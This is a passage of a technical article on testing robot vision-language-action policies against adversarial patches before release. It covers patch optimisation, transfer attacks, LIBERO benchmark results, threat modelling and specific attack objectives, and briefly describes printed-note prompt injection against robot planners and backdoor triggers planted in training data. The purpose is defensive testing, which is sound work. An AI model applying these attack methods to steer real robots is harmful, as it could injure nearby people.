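# Testing robots against adversarial patches before deployment

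## What an adversarial patch is and how it reaches a robot's actions

An adversarial patch is a localised, visible pattern optimised to make a vision-based model err. It may be a sticker, a printed sheet on a table or an image on a screen. Its maker computes the pattern in advance and then only has to place it in a camera's view. In a program that labels photographs, the resulting error is a wrong label, but in a robot it can also affect movement. For example, an arm may reach past the cup it should grasp, or a drone may fly closer to a person than it should. Testing a robot for this weakness before release means making such patches, placing them in its surroundings and measuring how much worse it performs.

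The idea grew out of an older finding that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can alter a neural network's output. Those changes seldom worked when the image was viewed through a real camera. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, attributed this to shifting viewpoints, lighting and camera noise. They accounted for such shifts when computing the changes, a method called expectation over transformation. They 3D-printed a turtle with a computed surface texture and photographed it 100 times from many angles. An image classifier, which picks one label for a whole picture, labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in 2. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign, shaped to look like graffiti. Their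 classifier gave the wrong label they had aimed for in 84.8% of the video frames they filmed from a moving car. They did not cover detectors, which must also find the sign in the scene.

Both of these attacks alter the object the classifier is supposed to recognise. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, instead made a separate, conspicuous sticker that was not designed for any particular scene. When they laid it on a table beside a banana, the classifier's output changed from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted into test images in the same way, was far less effective. That picture served as a control patch, which has the same size and position as the adversarial patch but has not been optimised. Comparing the two separates the effect of the optimisation from that of covering or cluttering the view.

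### Computing the pattern

An attacker makes a patch by adjusting its pixels to increase a network's errors, while leaving the network unchanged. Normal training instead adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, while the images stay fixed. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024), the patch starts as random noise. The attacker adds it to an image, runs the model and scores the error. The attacker then computes the gradient, which shows how fast the error would rise or fall if each colour value in the patch increased slightly. The attacker moves all the values a small step in the direction that raises the error, clips them to the range of real colours, and repeats. The patch in *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is 50 by 50 pixels with three colour channels, so each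 step adjusts 7,500 numbers.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write the general problem in a form that fits nearly all of this work:

$$\delta^{\star} \in \arg\max_{S(\delta)<\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x),\;T\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[J\big(P(x,\delta,T);\,\pi\big)\Big]$$

$$P(x,\delta,T) = (1-M_T)\odot x \;+\; M_T\odot R(\delta;T)$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch, an array of colour values, $S(\delta)$ is its area, and $\rho$ is a limit on that area. The camera image $x$ comes from $p(x)$, the range of images the robot meets in its tasks. $T$ is a random change of position, rotation or skew, drawn from a chosen collection $\mathcal{T}$, and $R(\delta;T)$ is the patch after that change. The mask $M_T$ is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, so $P$ is the camera image with the patch pasted over part of it. The model under attack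 is $\pi$, and $J$ is the error the attacker wants to raise, such as the distance between the robot's correct and actual movements. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over images and changes, and $\delta^{\star}$ is the patch that makes the average error highest. In practice, gradient steps find a strong patch but not necessarily the strongest, so a robot that withstands one computed patch may still fail against a better one.

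The average over $T$ is called the expectation over transformation. Each optimisation step draws fresh random changes, so only patterns that work under most of them keep improving. Without this averaging, the optimiser can settle on a pattern that works from one exact position and fails when the camera moves. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of changes generally requires a larger alteration of the object. The chosen range also only approximates the physical world. Eykholt and colleagues objected that synthetic changes can miss physical effects, so they also used photographs of real signs under varied conditions. Liu and colleagues go further for robot arms by modelling the patch as a 25-centimetre square lying in a simulated scene, projecting it into the views of both the fixed camera and the wrist camera, and letting objects in front of it hide parts of it.

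Computing a gradient requires access to the model's internals. An attack that uses them is a white-box attack, and one that works without them is a black-box attack. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes one kind of black-box attack, in which the attacker submits images and instructions to the robot's model and observes only the actions it returns. In another kind, the attacker optimises the patch on a different model, the surrogate, and then uses it against the target, or victim. The patch's effect on a model other than the surrogate is called transfer. Brown and colleagues tested this early on by optimising a patch on four classifiers and trying it on a fifth.

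A patch trained on a surrogate model can transfer to a victim model because the two may represent images in similar ways. Lu and colleagues compared the internal image features of two robot models and found that a single linear map from one to the other accounted for about 65% of the variation. A patch that shifts the surrogate's features far along the shared directions will tend to shift the victim's too. But the map leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, so a patch can also exploit features peculiar to the surrogate and have no effect on other models. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that the victim is robust.

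### Through a modular robot

A modular robot has separate components for detection, tracking, planning and control. The detector takes a camera frame and outputs boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. The tracker links those boxes over time. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the common design, in which a Kalman filter predicts each object's next position from its past position and velocity, then corrects the prediction with the new box that overlaps it best. To screen out detector mistakes, the tracker starts tracking a new object only after 6 frames of steady detection and stops tracking an old one only after 60 frames without a match, at the recommended settings and 30 frames per second. The planner uses the tracked objects to choose a path or a speed, and the controller turns that choice into motor commands.

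A patch directly affects only the detector. It can make a box disappear, create a false one, or move and resize an existing one, and the later components determine how this affects the robot's actions. The drone in *FlyTrap* (2025) follows a person or vehicle by camera, and its control module computes movement along three axes from the centre and area of the tracked box. A small box normally means a distant target, so a patch that shrinks the box can draw the drone closer. But if a stop sign disappears from the detector's output for ten frames, a tracker that keeps missing objects in memory for sixty frames will still retain it. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested the full chain of components in a simulated car and found that detector errors do not necessarily cause driving errors.

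### Through a vision-language-action model

Many newer robots replace the chain with a robot policy, a learned model that turns observations, and often an instruction, into actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built on a model that already handles pictures and text. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open one of the same name, which attack researchers have used heavily since. Two image encoders turn each small tile of a 224-by-224-pixel camera image into a list of numbers. A small network called a projector converts these lists into the form in which a language model represents words. The language backbone, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, then processes the tiles together with the words of the instruction and produces an action. In symbols:

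$$y = f_{\text{act}}\big(f_{\text{llm}}([\,f_{\text{prj}}(f_{\text{v}}(x)),\ \text{tok}(c)\,])\big)$$

where $x$ is the image, $c$ the instruction, $\text{tok}$ the step that cuts it into word pieces, $f_{\text{v}}$ the encoders, $f_{\text{prj}}$ the projector, $f_{\text{llm}}$ the backbone, $f_{\text{act}}$ the action output and $y$ the action. The tiles that show the patch enter the backbone on the same footing as the tiles that show the bowl or the gripper, and can influence every part of the action. Nothing in between outputs a labelled box that a tester could inspect or a tracker could smooth.

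A robot arm's action is usually seven numbers. The first three shift the hand along three axes, the next three turn it about those axes, and the last opens or closes the gripper. OpenVLA divides the usual range of each number into 256 bins and picks one bin for each, much as a language model picks the next word. In one respect, this makes an arm harder to disrupt than a classifier. Neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007 in Wang and colleagues' work on OpenVLA, so a patch that shifts a number by one bin hardly changes the arm's movement. To make the arm fail a task, the patch has to shift a number by many bins, or repeatedly by a few in the same direction.

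Later policies often output several actions at once, in a group called a chunk. FastWAM, the surrogate in *One Patch, Many Policies*, produces 32 actions of seven numbers each from one pair of camera images. It is a world action model, a robot policy that also uses predictions of how the scene will change.

### LIBERO, and why errors accumulate

Much of the evidence on patches and robot policies comes from one simulator benchmark. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it to study how robots learn one task after another, and attack researchers took it over. It has 130 household-style tasks with written instructions and 50 human demonstrations for each. Attack studies mostly use four suites of ten tasks:

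- LIBERO-Spatial asks the arm to put a bowl on a plate when there are two identical bowls in different places.
- LIBERO-Object asks it to pick up and place a different object in each task.
- LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout the same and changes what the arm should do with them.
- LIBERO-Long, also called LIBERO-10, has longer tasks that mix all of these demands.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. The simulator checks whether the robot met the goal, such as putting the bowl on the plate, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that meet it. The original OpenVLA failed on 46.3% of LIBERO-Long rollouts without a patch. FastWAM succeeds on 93% of rollouts in that suite, so far fewer ordinary failures could be mistaken for the effect of an attack.

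A robot's errors can compound, unlike those of a classifier labeling separate photographs. The robot operates in closed loop, meaning that each action changes what its cameras record next. If a patch makes the arm swing too far left, the wrist camera films the table from an unplanned position, and the bowl may have tipped over. Policies like these learn by imitating demonstrations, which contain few such scenes, so the next action would be less reliable even if the patch were no longer in view.

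In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy can recover once the patch is removed partway through a task. They ran a descendant of OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long with a patch pasted into both camera images, then restored the simulator to a state the attack had produced and let the policy continue with clean images. When restarted from the point where the patch first measurably affected the actions, the policy still finished 77.9% of tasks. When restarted five chunks later (two seconds of robot time), it finished 36.2%. Random errors of the same size, added directly to the actions, left 89.9% recoverable, so the size of the errors does not explain the damage. The patch drives the arm into states that are harder to recover from. The patch was at a fixed spot in the simulated images, and a printed one would not stay as steady in view.

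### Telling a patch from its neighbours

A patch can make a robot fail just by covering part of the scene. The control patch measures the size of this effect. The table gives success rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites, using a control patch with random content.

| Policy | No patch | Control patch | Adversarial patch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 71.7% | 0% | Wang and colleagues |
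| FastWAM (the surrogate) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 35.25% | Liu and colleagues |
| LaWAM (black-box victim) | 99% | 92.25% | 41.75% | Liu and colleagues |

A square of random colours under the object accounts for more than half of FastWAM's lost success. Comparing only the results with no patch and with the optimised patch would wrongly attribute the whole loss to optimisation. With the same kind of placement, LaWAM loses little success to the random square but a great deal to the optimised one.

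Ordinary visual changes can also make robots fail without an attacker. *OpenVLA* lists distracting and unfamiliar objects among the known weaknesses of learned manipulation policies. But a new poster on the wall is part of the normal variation between rooms, while a patch is the result of a long search for something harmful. Good results under changed lighting and clutter are therefore weak evidence that a robot can withstand patches. OpenVLA, for example, is vulnerable to patches even though random noise barely affects it.

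Readable text works by a different mechanism from an adversarial patch. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, placed printed notes in a robot's workspace, such as one ordering all items into the red basket, and gave photographs of the scene to general-purpose models acting as planners. The attack succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. They call it "physical in delivery but linguistic in mechanism" because the model follows the note's written instruction, whereas an adversarial patch need not mean anything to anyone. *CHAI* (2025) describes an attack that combines the two, using signs that carry a written command and have a design tuned by an optimiser.

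A backdoor trigger can look exactly like an adversarial patch or any household object, but the attacker has to act during training to make the model respond to it. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) altered 4% of a model's training demonstrations so that a popcorn container in view, together with the word "magic" in the instruction, set off a movement sequence of their choosing. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) needs to alter only 1%, and optimises the trigger's surface texture much as one would optimise a patch. Both attacks require access to the training data, which the maker of an adversarial patch doesn't need. Testing with patches is unlikely to uncover a backdoor, because a backdoored model performs normally until its trigger appears.

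## Why test before deployment, and against which attacker

Patch tests cost money and can delay a release, so a manufacturer that no law obliges to run them will want a reason. The usual argument has five premises:

1. People other than the operator can place objects where the robot's cameras will see them.
2. A small pattern on one of those objects can change the robot's actions.
3. Ordinary performance tests rarely reveal this weakness.
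4. The changed motion can injure someone or break something.
5. The fault is cheaper to correct before release than afterwards.

### How well the premises hold

Whether outsiders can put a patch in a robot's view depends more on the site than on the robot. A welding arm in a locked cell sees only what its operators bring in, whereas a delivery robot sees whatever passers-by stick on a lamp post. A warehouse arm falls in between, because strangers print the labels on the goods it handles. An attacker can also bring the patch to the robot. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) describes patches shown on a screen mounted on a small robot car, so the pattern can move, change and disappear.

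Evidence that a small pattern can change a robot's actions is strong in simulation and weaker on physical arms. Wang and colleagues' patches stopped OpenVLA from completing any simulated task. They also ran 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulation with a real UR10e arm and a fixed webcam. The attack succeeded in just over 43% of these trials, but they report no control patch for comparison. A small patch may have so much influence because it resembles the robot. Wang and colleagues noticed that some of their patches looked like the joints of an arm. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) examined a VLA's visual features under the same kind of attack and found robot-like features where the patch lay, as if a second, "phantom" robot were in the scene.

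Ordinary tests can completely miss a policy's weakness to adversarial patches. On LIBERO-Goal, Wu and colleagues measured 94% success with no patch, 95% with a random patch and 20% with an adversarial one. A tester who tried only the random patch would have passed that policy. Other policies are so fragile that an ordinary test can give a warning. On LIBERO-Long, the original OpenVLA's success rate fell from 54.2% to 24.2% with a random patch, and to 0.8% with an optimised one. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), black-and-white stripes can make a robot misjudge its distance from an obstacle. A performance test that includes a few striped surfaces might catch that.

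There is less evidence that the changed motion causes harm. Wang and colleagues judged that their arm's erratic movements posed significant risks to people, but they give no measurements of force or contact. In Wu and colleagues' simulated rollouts, every failure was a timeout and no object left the workspace, so an operator could fairly object that the arm hurt nobody. In the same experiments on LIBERO-Long, though, the arm spent an average of 8.9 steps touching the scene with the adversarial patch, compared with 3.9 with the random patch and 0.5 with no patch. On LIBERO-Goal there was almost no contact in any condition.

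LIBERO does not simulate people, and Wu and colleagues designed their patches to cause task failure rather than collisions, so timeouts there are weak evidence about a patch designed to cause contact. *Hidden in Plain Sight* is more relevant because its printed patches made a real Franka arm either freeze or move forward when it should not have. Freezing is usually safe, but moving forward is dangerous if someone's hand is in the way. A tester therefore has to record contact as well as task success to find out whether a patch can cause dangerous contact.

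Evidence that correcting a robot costs less before release is the hardest to find, and the premise rests mostly on general engineering sense. Before release, the maker can still move a camera, change the training data or lower a force limit in a single design. Afterwards, it has to alter every robot in use and repeat the safety checks. Remote updates reduce the difference for software, but not for hardware changes such as moving a camera. If only a more robust model will solve the problem, the correction is expensive both before and after release. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) estimates that training one can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times the computation of a normal model.

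### Objections to testing

Cruder sabotage is easier than an adversarial patch attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. A vandal can likewise tape over a robot's lens or pull out its plug. In *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, Laskov (2026) describes a recent attack in which the attacker puts tape directly over a car's camera or laser scanner. If an attacker only wants the robot to stop, a patch test adds little to an ordinary check for blocked cameras.

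Covering the camera lens is less useful to an attacker who wants the robot to make a particular motion. A covered lens gives a dark or blurred image, which software can detect and respond to by stopping the robot, while a patch leaves the rest of the picture normal. An attacker who uses a patch also never has to touch the robot and can leave before it starts work. Crude interference may not always be so easy to handle, however. *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press article, reports that a blurred spot on the camera led an AI-controlled robot to grab a knife. If that holds up, it is a reason to test dirty lenses as well as patches.

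Attackers may also lack access to the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that real attackers on network intrusion detection software cannot see gradients or send queries. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed practitioners and concluded that academic research tends to overstate what attackers can do. For robots, an attacker's access depends on where the policy came from. If it was derived from a public model, an attacker can optimise a patch on the public version and hope it transfers to the robot's policy. Liu and colleagues did this successfully against policies they treated as closed.

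Transfer can also fail. When *Hidden in Plain Sight* tried Lu and colleagues' transferable attack on $\pi_0$-FAST, a VLA that encodes its actions differently from OpenVLA, the robot failed 26.0% of rollouts, compared with 20.8% when an unoptimised picture replaced the patch. A competing group ran that comparison and may not have tuned the attack as its inventors would. A company that trained its own policy from scratch and keeps it on a guarded server has some grounds for this objection, but one that fine-tuned OpenVLA does not.

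The objection I would expect a sceptical manager to press hardest is that nobody has done this outside a laboratory.

A news search in December 2026 for patch attacks on working robots returned nine results, all research or demonstrations. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, includes a report on doctored stop signs, but that report describes laboratory work by Eykholt and colleagues. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning, most of them from a public list called MITRE ATLAS. The only printed patch among them, worn on a hat to defeat face recognition, came from academics. The thieves who took $77 million from a Chinese government tax office used stolen photographs and deepfakes.

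*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who computes gradients. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concluded that attacks on machine learning are less common than other security incidents.

One news search is weak evidence, and some attacks could go unreported. An arm that times out because of a patch looks much like one that times out for any other reason, and nobody keeps the printed patch. Still, the lack of reports suggests that such attacks are currently rare, which should affect how much a company spends on testing.

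Raff and colleagues offer a way to weigh rarity against cost. Let $A$ be the normal model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that come from an attacker, $c_n$ the cost of an ordinary error and $c_a$ the cost of an error under attack. A more robust model usually loses some accuracy. Their break-even equation, rearranged, gives the largest loss worth accepting:

$$z^{\star} = \frac{p\,c_a\,A}{(1-p)\,c_n + p\,c_a}$$

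If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the largest acceptable loss in accuracy from using a robust model is $pA$, where $p$ is the share of inputs that come from attackers and $A$ is the ordinary model's accuracy. With 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs from attackers, the robust model may lose at most 0.95 percentage points. Most companies face far fewer attacks than that, so Raff and colleagues advise most of them against robust models. But they acknowledge that an attack may do much more harm than an ordinary error, and this could be true of robots working near people. Suppose a robot encounters a patch in one of every 100,000 picks, and the resulting injury is as harmful as 10,000 dropped items. The acceptable loss is then about 8.6 points. These numbers are invented, but they show that the rarity of attacks is not enough to rule out a robust model while the possible harm is unknown.

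Their advice also concerns expensive robust models, which are a separate expense from testing. For most of their cases, they think other safeguards and a thorough red-team analysis, in which a company attacks its own system to find weaknesses, could be enough. A patch test is one such analysis. They do recommend robust models for products that ship the model to customers, where a motivated attacker can extract it. A robot that carries its policy on board is such a product.

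### Describing the attacker

A robot can pass a test against one attacker and fail against another, so the tester has to write down which attacker the test represents. Gilmer and colleagues ask for the attacker's goal, knowledge and available actions, and for who moves first. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) adds that the scenarios should be systematic and reproducible. Once a robot is on sale, its maker has moved first, and an attacker can fit a patch to its policy. A test that only replays patches from older papers is too lenient because those patches were made before the policy and were not fitted to it.

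The attacker's access to the model usually matters most. A white-box test suits a robot that customers can take apart, or one whose former engineers may have kept a copy of the policy. It is also close to a worst case. For a policy on a guarded server, a white-box result alone may exaggerate the danger, and a transfer test from the most similar public model is more relevant. A transfer test from a single unrelated surrogate would be too easy to pass.

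A test against a black-box attacker should also limit the number of queries. *Hidden in Plain Sight* allows 100 rounds of 2,048 queries by default, or 204,800 for one patch, which would take 57 hours at one query per second. In one of its experiments, cutting each round to 128 queries reduced the failure rate from 100% to 49%. A limit of a few hundred queries makes the test too easy for a robot with an open programming interface. A passer-by cannot submit any queries, and a test with 200,000 is irrelevant if the robot accepts no outside images.

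Patch size should be in centimetres, because that is what someone carries into the room. Research often gives it as a share of the image instead. For a square patch facing a camera with a square image, the conversion is

$$s = 2d\,\tan(\theta/2)\,\sqrt{f}$$

where $s$ is the side of the patch, $d$ its distance from the lens, $\theta$ the camera's angle of view and $f$ the share of the image it fills. With a 60-degree view, 5% of the image is a 26-centimetre square at one metre, an 8-centimetre square at 30 centimetres and a 77-centimetre square at three metres. Pasting the same 5% into the views of a fixed camera and a wrist camera can therefore represent two physical patches of quite different sizes. Wang and colleagues varied the share from 3% to 10% and found that failures rose with size, so a generous percentage can turn a sticker into a poster without anyone noticing.

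Placement affects both who can mount the attack and how well it works. An attacker needs only a moment's access to leave a printed sheet on the table, where it may stay in view for hours. Someone can mail an object with a patch on it, but the patch moves when the robot picks the object up. A wall has room for a large print, though a downward-facing camera may never see it. A patch on clothing comes into view just when a person is within the robot's reach, but folds distort it. A sticker on the gripper stays in front of the wrist camera all day, but someone has to touch the robot to put it there. Testing only the most convenient placement may miss the one an attacker would use.

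The result also depends on how long the patch is in view. In the LIBERO-Goal half of Wu and colleagues' recovery experiment, the policy still finished 93.5% of tasks after an extra 0.4 seconds under the patch, but only 39.3% after two seconds. A patch on a passing jacket is therefore a different threat from one on a sheet left on the table, and a test that keeps the patch in every frame would overstate the danger from the jacket. An attacker may also control the timing. The Franka arm in *Hidden in Plain Sight* froze when the printed patch came into view, resumed when it was removed and froze again when it returned.

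The goal chosen for an attack determines which patch the optimiser produces. Wang and colleagues designed one attack to hold the hand's three position changes at zero, and it caused 100% task failure in simulation. For a person standing nearby, though, a motionless hand may be the safest outcome. If a tester optimises a patch for task failure and sees no collisions, the result does not show whether an attacker who wants a collision could cause one. To test for that, the tester should optimise the patch to steer the robot towards a place where a person might be, using a dummy or a force sensor in place of the person.

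### An attacker who sees only the start of a task

Many attacks assume that the attacker can optimise over recordings of the whole task. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the Wang and colleagues above) studies an attacker who sees only the first 10 to 40 camera frames of a task that may run for up to 520 steps, then fixes one patch that stays in view for the rest. The attacker's access to the policy is much less restricted. It can query the policy and use internal signals such as attention maps, so the method does not cover a fully black-box policy.

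The attacker first chooses where to put the patch. An attention map scores how strongly each word of the instruction attends to each tile of the image. For the last observed frame, the attacker takes each tile's highest score across all words, then selects the three-by-three block of tiles with the largest total, an area of 42 by 42 pixels.

The pattern then has two jobs. It should draw the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction, and it should bend the path of the hand. To find a suitable bend, the attacker extends the observed path in 100 random directions, fits a smooth curve through each extension and keeps the direction $u^{\star}$ with the greatest increase in curvature. With the default weights, the optimiser raises

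$$\sum_{t=1}^{K}\sum_{n} d_{n,t}^{\,2} \;+\; 12\sum_{t=1}^{K}\cos\big(\hat{a}_t,\,u^{\star}\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of frames observed, $d_{n,t}$ is how far the attention for noun $n$ has moved in frame $t$, and $\hat{a}_t$ is the direction of movement the policy chooses with the patch in view.

The table gives OpenVLA's failure rates in LIBERO under this attack.

| Frames observed | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
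|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.4% | 83.2% | 47.0% | 71.0% | 58.7% |
| 30 | 73.8% | 90.7% | 72.8% | 86.6% | 81.0% |
| 40 | 72.4% | 89.7% | 71.7% | 89.1% | 80.7% |

With the same 30 frames, the strongest of three older attacks caused an average failure rate of about 59%. Hume, a VLA with a different architecture, failed 84% of the time under the new attack. So an attacker does not need to see the whole task, although ten frames are often too few.

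These raw failure rates include failures that would have happened without a patch, though it is hard to say how many. In the earlier Wang group's tests, OpenVLA failed nearly half of LIBERO-Long without any attack, yet the new study reports a failure rate of only 12.0% on that suite under one of the older attacks. The two studies evidently did not share a baseline, so subtracting one study's figure from the other's would be a mistake.

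Timing also limits the threat. Computing a patch from 30 frames took about 50 seconds on an H100, a data-centre processor. At the 20 steps per second that Wu and colleagues used, even a 520-step rollout lasts only 26 seconds, so the observed task would end before the attacker could finish computing the patch, let alone print it. The attack is more plausible against a robot that repeats its work, because someone can watch one run and place the patch before a later one.

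For the physical trials, the group printed an 18-centimetre square patch and mounted it on a rigid support facing an overhead camera. OpenVLA controlled a ROKAE arm through two tasks, with 50 trials of each task in each condition. The success rate fell from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger between bowls. Chance cannot plausibly explain such large drops, but the trials had no control patch, so a plain board of the same size in the workspace might have caused part of them.

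### A picking arm beside people

An imaginary robot arm moves returned goods from a table into bins while staff work next to it. One camera looks straight down from a metre above the table, another sits on the wrist, and both have a 60-degree field of view. The policy is a fine-tuned version of a public VLA, and every arm sold carries a copy. The robot accepts no images from outside sources, and visitors sometimes walk past it.

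A 26-centimetre sheet on the table fills 5% of the overhead view, which makes it a reasonable upper size for something a visitor might leave behind. A 10-centimetre parcel label fills under 1% of that view but about 8% of the wrist camera's view when the gripper is 30 centimetres away, so testers should run the label attack with both cameras working. They should spend the most effort on the attacker who has a copy of the policy, because that attacker can optimise the patch directly for contact.

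| Attacker | Access | Patch and time in view | Goal | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | Public parent model, no queries | 26 cm sheet on the table, for hours | Stop the task or steer the arm | Test: needs only a moment's access |
| Sender of goods | Public parent model, no queries | 10 cm label on an item, for seconds | Steer the arm | Test: never has to enter the building |
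| Owner of an identical arm | Full copy of the policy | 26 cm sheet on the table, for the whole task | Cause contact | Test: closest to the worst case, with injury possible |
| Wearer of a printed shirt | Public parent model, no queries | 30 cm print, for seconds at a time | Cause contact | Test: the pattern appears when a person is within reach |
| Remote outsider | 200,000 queries | Any | Any | Exclude: the robot accepts no outside images; reconsider if that changes |
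| Person who hangs a poster | Any | Large print on a wall | Any | Exclude: neither camera sees the walls in normal work; confirm this from recordings |
| Person who tampers with the gripper or lens | Any | Sticker or tape, all day | Any | Exclude from patch tests: cover with inspections each shift and a blocked-camera check |

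## Making the test patches

To make the patches, the tester has to choose an objective and a model to compute it on. The objective is the formula for the error $J$ that the optimiser increases.

### Objectives on the robot's actions

The standard attack on a classifier lowers the probability of the correct answer. This seems poorly suited to OpenVLA, which divides the range of each movement into 256 bins, because neighbouring bins give almost the same movement. If the range runs from 2.5 centimetres left to 2.5 centimetres right in a single step, each bin is about 0.2 millimetres wide. Shifting the prediction by one bin counts as a full success for the attack, but the policy can correct so small an error when it receives the next camera image.

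Wang and colleagues wrote three objectives with this in mind. The first, the untargeted action discrepancy attack (UADA), pushes each number towards whichever end of its range is farther from the correct value. Picking a single bin is an abrupt choice with no useful gradient, so they replace it with an average over all the bins, weighted by probability:

$$y^{i}_{\text{soft}}=\sum_{b=1}^{256}p^{i}_{b}\,v_b,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{UADA}}=\mathbb{E}\sum_i\big(y^{i}_{\text{soft}}-y^{i}_{\text{far}}\big)^2$$

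Here $p^i_b$ is the probability of bin $b$ for number $i$ with the patch in view, $v_b$ is the bin's position on a scale from 0 to 1, and $y^i_{\text{far}}$ is the farther end of the range. The attacker adjusts the patch to make this loss small.

The untargeted position-aware attack (UPA) concerns only the three numbers that move the hand, and aims to send it the wrong way:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UPA}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\,\frac{\hat{y}\cdot y}{\|\hat{y}\|\,\|y\|}+\beta\,\frac{1}{\|\hat{y}-y\|}\right]$$

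where $\hat{y}$ is the movement with the patch in view, $y$ is the correct one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The first term is the cosine of the angle between the two movements, which is lowest when the hand goes in the opposite direction. The second shrinks as the movements grow apart. In the targeted manipulation attack (TMA), the attacker picks a bin $t_i$ for each attacked number and raises its probability by minimising $-\log p^i_{t_i}$.

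The group computed its patches on the version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO-Long, then tested them in all four suites, using the version fine-tuned for each suite. In the table, "action discrepancy" is the average distance from the correct action, as a share of the largest distance possible.

| Patch | Numbers attacked | Average failure rate | Action discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.5% | |
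| Random noise | | 28.3% | |
| Plain classifier attack | First position change | 99.8% | 14.1% |
| UADA | First position change | 99.8% | 21.0% |
| UADA | All three position changes | 100% | 17.9% |
| UPA | All three position changes | 89.7% | 14.5% |
| TMA, target zero | All three position changes | 100% | |

The plain classifier attack did as well as UADA at causing task failures, which is surprising given the argument about bins. Lowering the probability of the right bin evidently still moved the predictions a long way. UADA's advantage is that it causes larger errors, so it is better suited to a tester who worries about large, sudden movements than to one who only counts failed tasks. UPA looks weaker, but its exact failure rate is uncertain. Wang and colleagues report a different rate for UPA, 93.4%, in a tuning experiment that used the same weights, and the differences in failure rate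 between the weights they tried are not much larger than the gap between the two figures.

TMA's failure rate depends heavily on the target. Holding the hand's first position change at zero produced a 99.5% failure rate. Targeting values of ±0.5 and ±1.0 instead produced rates between 74.2% and 87.8%, and the predictions landed farther from the extreme targets than from the moderate ones. Holding one of the hand's rotations at zero produced only 67.6%, and 37.4% in LIBERO-Object, because many of these tasks never need that rotation. A tester who tried only the rotation might have concluded that OpenVLA partly resists targeted attacks.

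### Objectives on features and attention

An attacker who cannot run the whole policy may still have its image encoder. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, attack only the features that the encoder and projector produce. Their method, EDPA, raises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\cos(p_i,p'_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\cos(p_i,p'_j)/\tau}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p'_i,w_j)\big|$$

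The encoder turns the image into $N$ tiles, where $p_i$ is the list of numbers for tile $i$ without the patch and $p'_i$ is the list with it. The instruction has $M$ word pieces, and $w_j$ stands for the $j$-th. The first loss is high when a tile with the patch resembles other tiles at least as much as it resembles itself without the patch, and $\tau$ sets how sharply this loss separates similar tiles. The second loss measures how much the patch changes the match between the image and the instruction. Xu and colleagues weight the first loss 0.8 and the second 0.2.

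These patches made OpenVLA fail every rollout in all four suites, compared with about 47% of rollouts under random noise. They also raised the failure rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster descendant of OpenVLA, to 65%, about 50 points above noise. For $\pi_0$, a VLA from a different family, the failure rate reached 46%, about 27 points above noise. "Model-agnostic" in the title means that the method needs no knowledge of the robot arm or the action format. The attacker still needs the encoder weights of the policy under attack, so this doesn't test what an outsider with no access could do.

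OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_0$ use two cameras, and Xu and colleagues pasted a separately optimised patch into each view. A printed sheet has the same pattern for both cameras, so to test a physical threat, the tester should compute a single pattern and project it into both views.

Lu and colleagues built their objective for transfer from a surrogate to other policies. They raise

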